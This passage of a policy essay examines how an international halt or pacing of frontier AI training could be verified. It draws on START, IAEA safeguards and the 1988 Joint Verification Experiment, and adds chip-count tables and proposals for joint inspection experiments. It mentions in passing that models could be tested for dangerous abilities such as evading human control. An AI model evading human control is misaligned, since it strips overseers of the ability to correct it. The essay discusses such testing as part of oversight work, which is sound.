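Much of the public demand for verification tools has come from people who build AI. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 28 July 2026, which, according to Amodo, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a halt.

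Amodei made the same distinction in September, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that it can be verified. The White House later advocated a measure similar to the first step for the whole American AI industry, so the administration has accepted some outside scrutiny at home in principle.

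Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a halt more directly in November, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. The first is a strong objection to a halt by the United States alone but a weak one to a verified halt that also binds China. This may explain why he also said, as Betz reported, that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. The other two reasons would apply even if verification were perfect.

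People who support a halt mainly dispute the claim about safety. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. MIRI's researchers think nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, so slower training would only postpone the danger. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The two sides disagree partly about what safety research can achieve in a couple of years, which better verification cannot settle.

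The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) takes a position between theirs and the administration's. It recommends that the two governments discuss pacing with each other and share AI research. Supporters of pacing and supporters of a halt can also back the same engineering work, since both policies need much the same equipment.

### Counting missiles under START

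The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspections of some of their most secret weapons. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, each could have no more than 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. They exchanged lists of weapons and locations, then sent inspectors to check them.

To check the number of warheads on a missile, inspectors arrived at a base with little notice and chose one missile. The host opened the missile's front section and could cover the warheads, as long as inspectors could still count them. The inspectors learned whether the missile carried more warheads than declared, but not how the warheads worked. Americans also kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could check vehicles big enough to carry a missile.

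START took nine years to negotiate, with a long interruption, and another three to enter into force. Its inspectors could build on experience from an earlier treaty on shorter-range missiles, under which American inspectors went to Votkinsk in 1988.

Counting chips is much like counting missiles, and seals or cameras could serve the same purpose. But an operator can switch a chip from permitted inference to forbidden training with a command, whereas the number of warheads on a missile stays the same after inspectors leave unless someone opens it again. The United States and the Soviet Union also had roughly equal arsenals, which made equal limits acceptable to both. Unlike the missiles, which belonged to governments, most AI chips belong to companies with customers and shareholders.

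### Accounting for material under IAEA safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks how much uranium or plutonium enters a plant, how much leaves and how much remains. The operator reports these figures, and inspectors verify them with scales, radiation detectors and samples. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency calls 8 kg of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, a "significant quantity". It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

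A halt could define a "significant quantity" of computing, as nuclear safeguards do for plutonium. One H100 at half speed performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so reaching the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or under six hours at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors who miss a visit to a plutonium store can weigh the plutonium the following month, but they can measure past computing only if someone recorded it.

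The IAEA has useful experience of protecting commercial secrets. Centrifuges for enriching uranium are sensitive because their design would help other countries make bombs. From 1980 to 1983, six countries, the IAEA and the European nuclear agency Euratom worked out how to inspect enrichment plants that use them. They agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times, at short notice, and do the rest of their work outside the halls. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and negotiated its standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons in 1970 and 1971, so it was an established institution with trained staff long before it settled how to inspect centrifuge plants.

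Those inspections still missed Iraq's secret programme to build a nuclear bomb, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Part of the work took place at a site where the IAEA regularly visited declared equipment. The agency did not adopt a model agreement giving inspectors wider access until 1997. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it monitored declared chips closely but never inspected neighbouring buildings.

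The IAEA is also a weaker political precedent than it appears. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, so they are exempt from its compulsory inspections and only offer selected civilian sites for inspection. Countries that accept full inspections can still withdraw nuclear material from inspection for some military uses, such as submarine reactors. China has never opened its nuclear arsenal to foreign inspectors under a treaty like START, although it does accept inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

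### Measuring explosions together in 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment is the closest precedent for testing equipment that neither side trusts. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons. The US Senate had still not approved the treaty when the American government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Part of the evidence was misleading, because the rock beneath the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so explosions there look larger from far away.

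The two governments disagreed about how to measure the size of a nuclear test. The Soviet side preferred distant seismometers, while the American side preferred a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a larger explosion crushes it faster, so technicians can estimate the explosion's size from how quickly the cable shortens. But a cable that close could also pick up signals that reveal the bomb's design, so technicians had to block those signals and let the host examine the equipment.

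The two governments tried both methods at both sites. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The governments had announced the plan in December 1987, so preparing and carrying out both tests took about nine months. They signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

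An experiment like this could answer some of the same questions about AI. Suppose a Huawei chip uses twice as much power as an Nvidia chip for the same calculation (an invented ratio). An American inspector whose formula is based on Nvidia chips would then overestimate a Chinese site's computing by a factor of two. Two teams measuring the same racks would find the mistake before anyone based an accusation on it.

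However, the scientists in 1988 had to measure one number at a time and place they knew in advance, and physics fixed the relationship between the shock wave and the explosion. An inspector at a data centre has to watch constantly for a violation that the operator is trying to hide, and a new algorithm can change what training looks like.

### When inspections sink a treaty

The 1963 test-ban talks show the risk of asking for too much access. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for underground explosions, but the Soviet Union offered only two or three. They could not agree, so the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground testing legal. War on the Rocks points out that this exception covered exactly the tests that required intrusive checks.

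Negotiators on AI could end up with a similar bargain. They might ban training runs large enough to detect through chip counts and satellites, and leave smaller runs and research on algorithms alone. Such a treaty would be much easier to sign than MIRI's draft. It could still slow frontier development considerably for a few years, but it would weaken as developers learned to do more with smaller runs, much as nuclear testing continued underground for decades after the 1963 treaty.

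### Unequal stocks of chips

The same rule would affect the two countries differently because the United States has far more chips. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about five times China's computing power in large AI supercomputers. The table uses that ratio with round numbers. It also assumes that all of a country's chips could work on one training run at 50% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, which overstates what either country could do.

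| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of H100 equivalents (illustrative) | 7.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Chips hidden by a 1% error in the count | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| Error that would hide 32,000 chips | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Time to train with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 37 hours | 8 days |
| Time to train with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 months | 2.1 years |

The third row matters because 32,000 hidden H100s would need about a year to repeat the largest training run of late 2025. If both countries want the same assurance, American records have to be five times as accurate as Chinese ones. American companies would also have to admit inspectors to more sites. Washington might therefore prefer to allow both sides the same percentage of unaccounted-for chips, while Beijing would have good reason to insist on the same number.

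The last two rows show what would happen if the agreement collapsed. Both countries could quickly repeat a training run of the size seen in 2025, but the United States could complete one a hundred times larger about 20 months sooner than China could. China would therefore take a greater risk by freezing its models while it had fewer chips. It might ask to build more chips during the halt or demand that the United States retire some. An American president would find either concession hard to defend at home.

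Naval powers faced a similar problem in the 1920s. The Washington treaty of 1922 fixed the tonnage of British, American and Japanese battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the lower figure, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A ratio that reflects the balance of power when it is signed can later become intolerable to the country with the smaller share.

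### Export controls

American export controls keep China's stock of AI chips small and give China a reason to distrust American offers. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent. Bessent said the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them because China wanted to build its own chips. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

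That combination may suit pacing, under which the United States would keep building better models, but it is harder to reconcile with a halt. China would have to declare every chip, including smuggled ones and those from its own factories, to the United States, which could use the list to tighten its sanctions. American officials would worry that relaxing the controls would give China the means to race ahead if the halt failed.

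As part of the bargain, the United States could sell China chips for inference at sites that admit inspectors, and stop deliveries if China expelled the inspectors. China would gain computing power and the United States would learn where the chips were. This would work best if the chips were monitored from the factory onwards, and it would not cover chips that China makes itself.

### Military data centres

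Bessent's agreement about human involvement covers decisions in war. It says nothing about the military's data centres, the likeliest place for a forbidden project.

A limited exemption might be tolerable if the limit on training were near today's frontier. Each country could keep, for example, 10,000 H100 equivalents at secret military sites. That would take up about a third of the 32,000 chips that could go unmonitored, leaving less room for counting errors and illegal chips. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, no useful exemption would be possible, because 10,000 chips could exceed it in a little over two days.

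Someone would also have to confirm that the exempt sites held only 10,000 chips. Inspectors could count the chips going in and watch the exits, as at Votkinsk, without seeing what the chips computed. A military site with slow outside connections and no new deliveries would at least be unable to grow unnoticed. A halt could also leave out the weapons themselves, which *Verification for International AI Governance* describes as the hardest case, because a drone needs fewer chips to run a finished model than it would take to train a new one.

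### Other countries and open-weight models

China and the United States disagree about who else should take part. In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "exclusive" groups in AI after the United States signed a supply-chain pact with nine countries, as 曾 reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). China prefers to work through the United Nations, which would give poorer countries a voice but would make negotiations slow. Most UN members also have no large AI data centres to inspect.

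The United States and China could make a deal first, but the countries that make chips or host large data centres would have to join soon afterwards. The new American rules on rented chips require governments and cloud companies to know who the real customers are, and inspectors would need the same information.

Open-weight models are another source of conflict. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China has been courting other countries with open-source AI. A halt would leave China with no new, stronger models to give away. If a third country trained a downloaded model beyond the agreed limit, Washington and Beijing would both want to stop it, and cooperating on that would probably be easier than inspecting each other. But either might be tempted to protect a friendly government.

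### Responding to a violation

Distrust will affect how the United States and China respond to every report of cheating. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes two countries that each see the other as the problem, so neither is likely to give the other the benefit of the doubt. Intelligence agencies could also find it hard to prove cheating, because showing their evidence could expose the spy or satellite that supplied it.

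Past violations show that detection can be much quicker than a remedy. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a treaty on missile defence prohibited it. The Soviet government denied any violation until 1989. In 1992, IAEA inspectors noticed that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent. North Korea refused their request for further inspections and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty on missile defence survived a six-year dispute because one unfinished radar changed the military balance very little. A training run could finish before a dispute about it was settled, even if the dispute lasted only six months.

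Governments therefore need to agree on a response that begins before a dispute is settled. The agreement could require an operator to switch off a suspicious cluster within 24 hours and keep it off until inspectors report. If the operator refused, the other country could resume its own training, up to the amount of computing under suspicion. This threat is more credible than a threat of war because carrying it out would do little harm to the country that made it. But it works only if that country still has enough chips, which is a reason not to destroy them. It would also be a poor response for anyone who thinks a single large training run could be catastrophic.

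The UN Security Council could not be relied on to punish either country, because both have a veto. Smaller countries could still face sanctions that both great powers supported, and might reasonably complain that the rules bound only them.

### First steps that both could accept

The most promising first step is joint research on verification. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judge possible projects by whether they would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other. They find that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Shih and colleagues also favour joint research, and say officials and companies will need to help find practical arrangements.

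A small experiment modelled on the one in 1988 would meet both criteria. Each country could bring its own monitoring equipment to a rack of H200s, the chip that the United States already licenses for China and that Amodo is using in its pilot. The rack would run an open-weight model, so neither side would expose any secret weights. In each of 20 sessions, one team would toss a coin to decide whether to run only inference or hide some training as well, and the other team would have to say which it had done. A team that was guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. The teams would then swap roles and repeat the test on Chinese chips.

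The experiment could begin without a treaty, and unofficial groups could prepare it, though American export rules might require licences for some of the work. In 1986, two years before the official experiment, American scientists from a private environmental group worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near the Soviet test site. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly suggests talks between non-government experts on less sensitive subjects, and official talks to share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for other common ground by systematically analysing both countries' policies.

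Governments could also start with information they can already partly check. They could agree on how to count a training run's FLOP and how to convert Huawei and Nvidia chips into the same unit. Each could then declare its ten largest civilian data centres, most of which the other can see from space. Declarations that matched the satellite images would reveal few secrets. If there were a discrepancy, both sides could practise resolving it while little was at stake.

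Through joint work, a government that wanted to cheat would learn how its rival's equipment worked, so each country would probably withhold its best methods. The talks could also become a substitute for any limit, which would suit governments that wanted to look responsible without slowing down. The scientists in 1988 were testing ways to enforce a 150-kiloton limit that their governments had accepted 14 years earlier, but the governments now discussing AI have not named a numerical limit.
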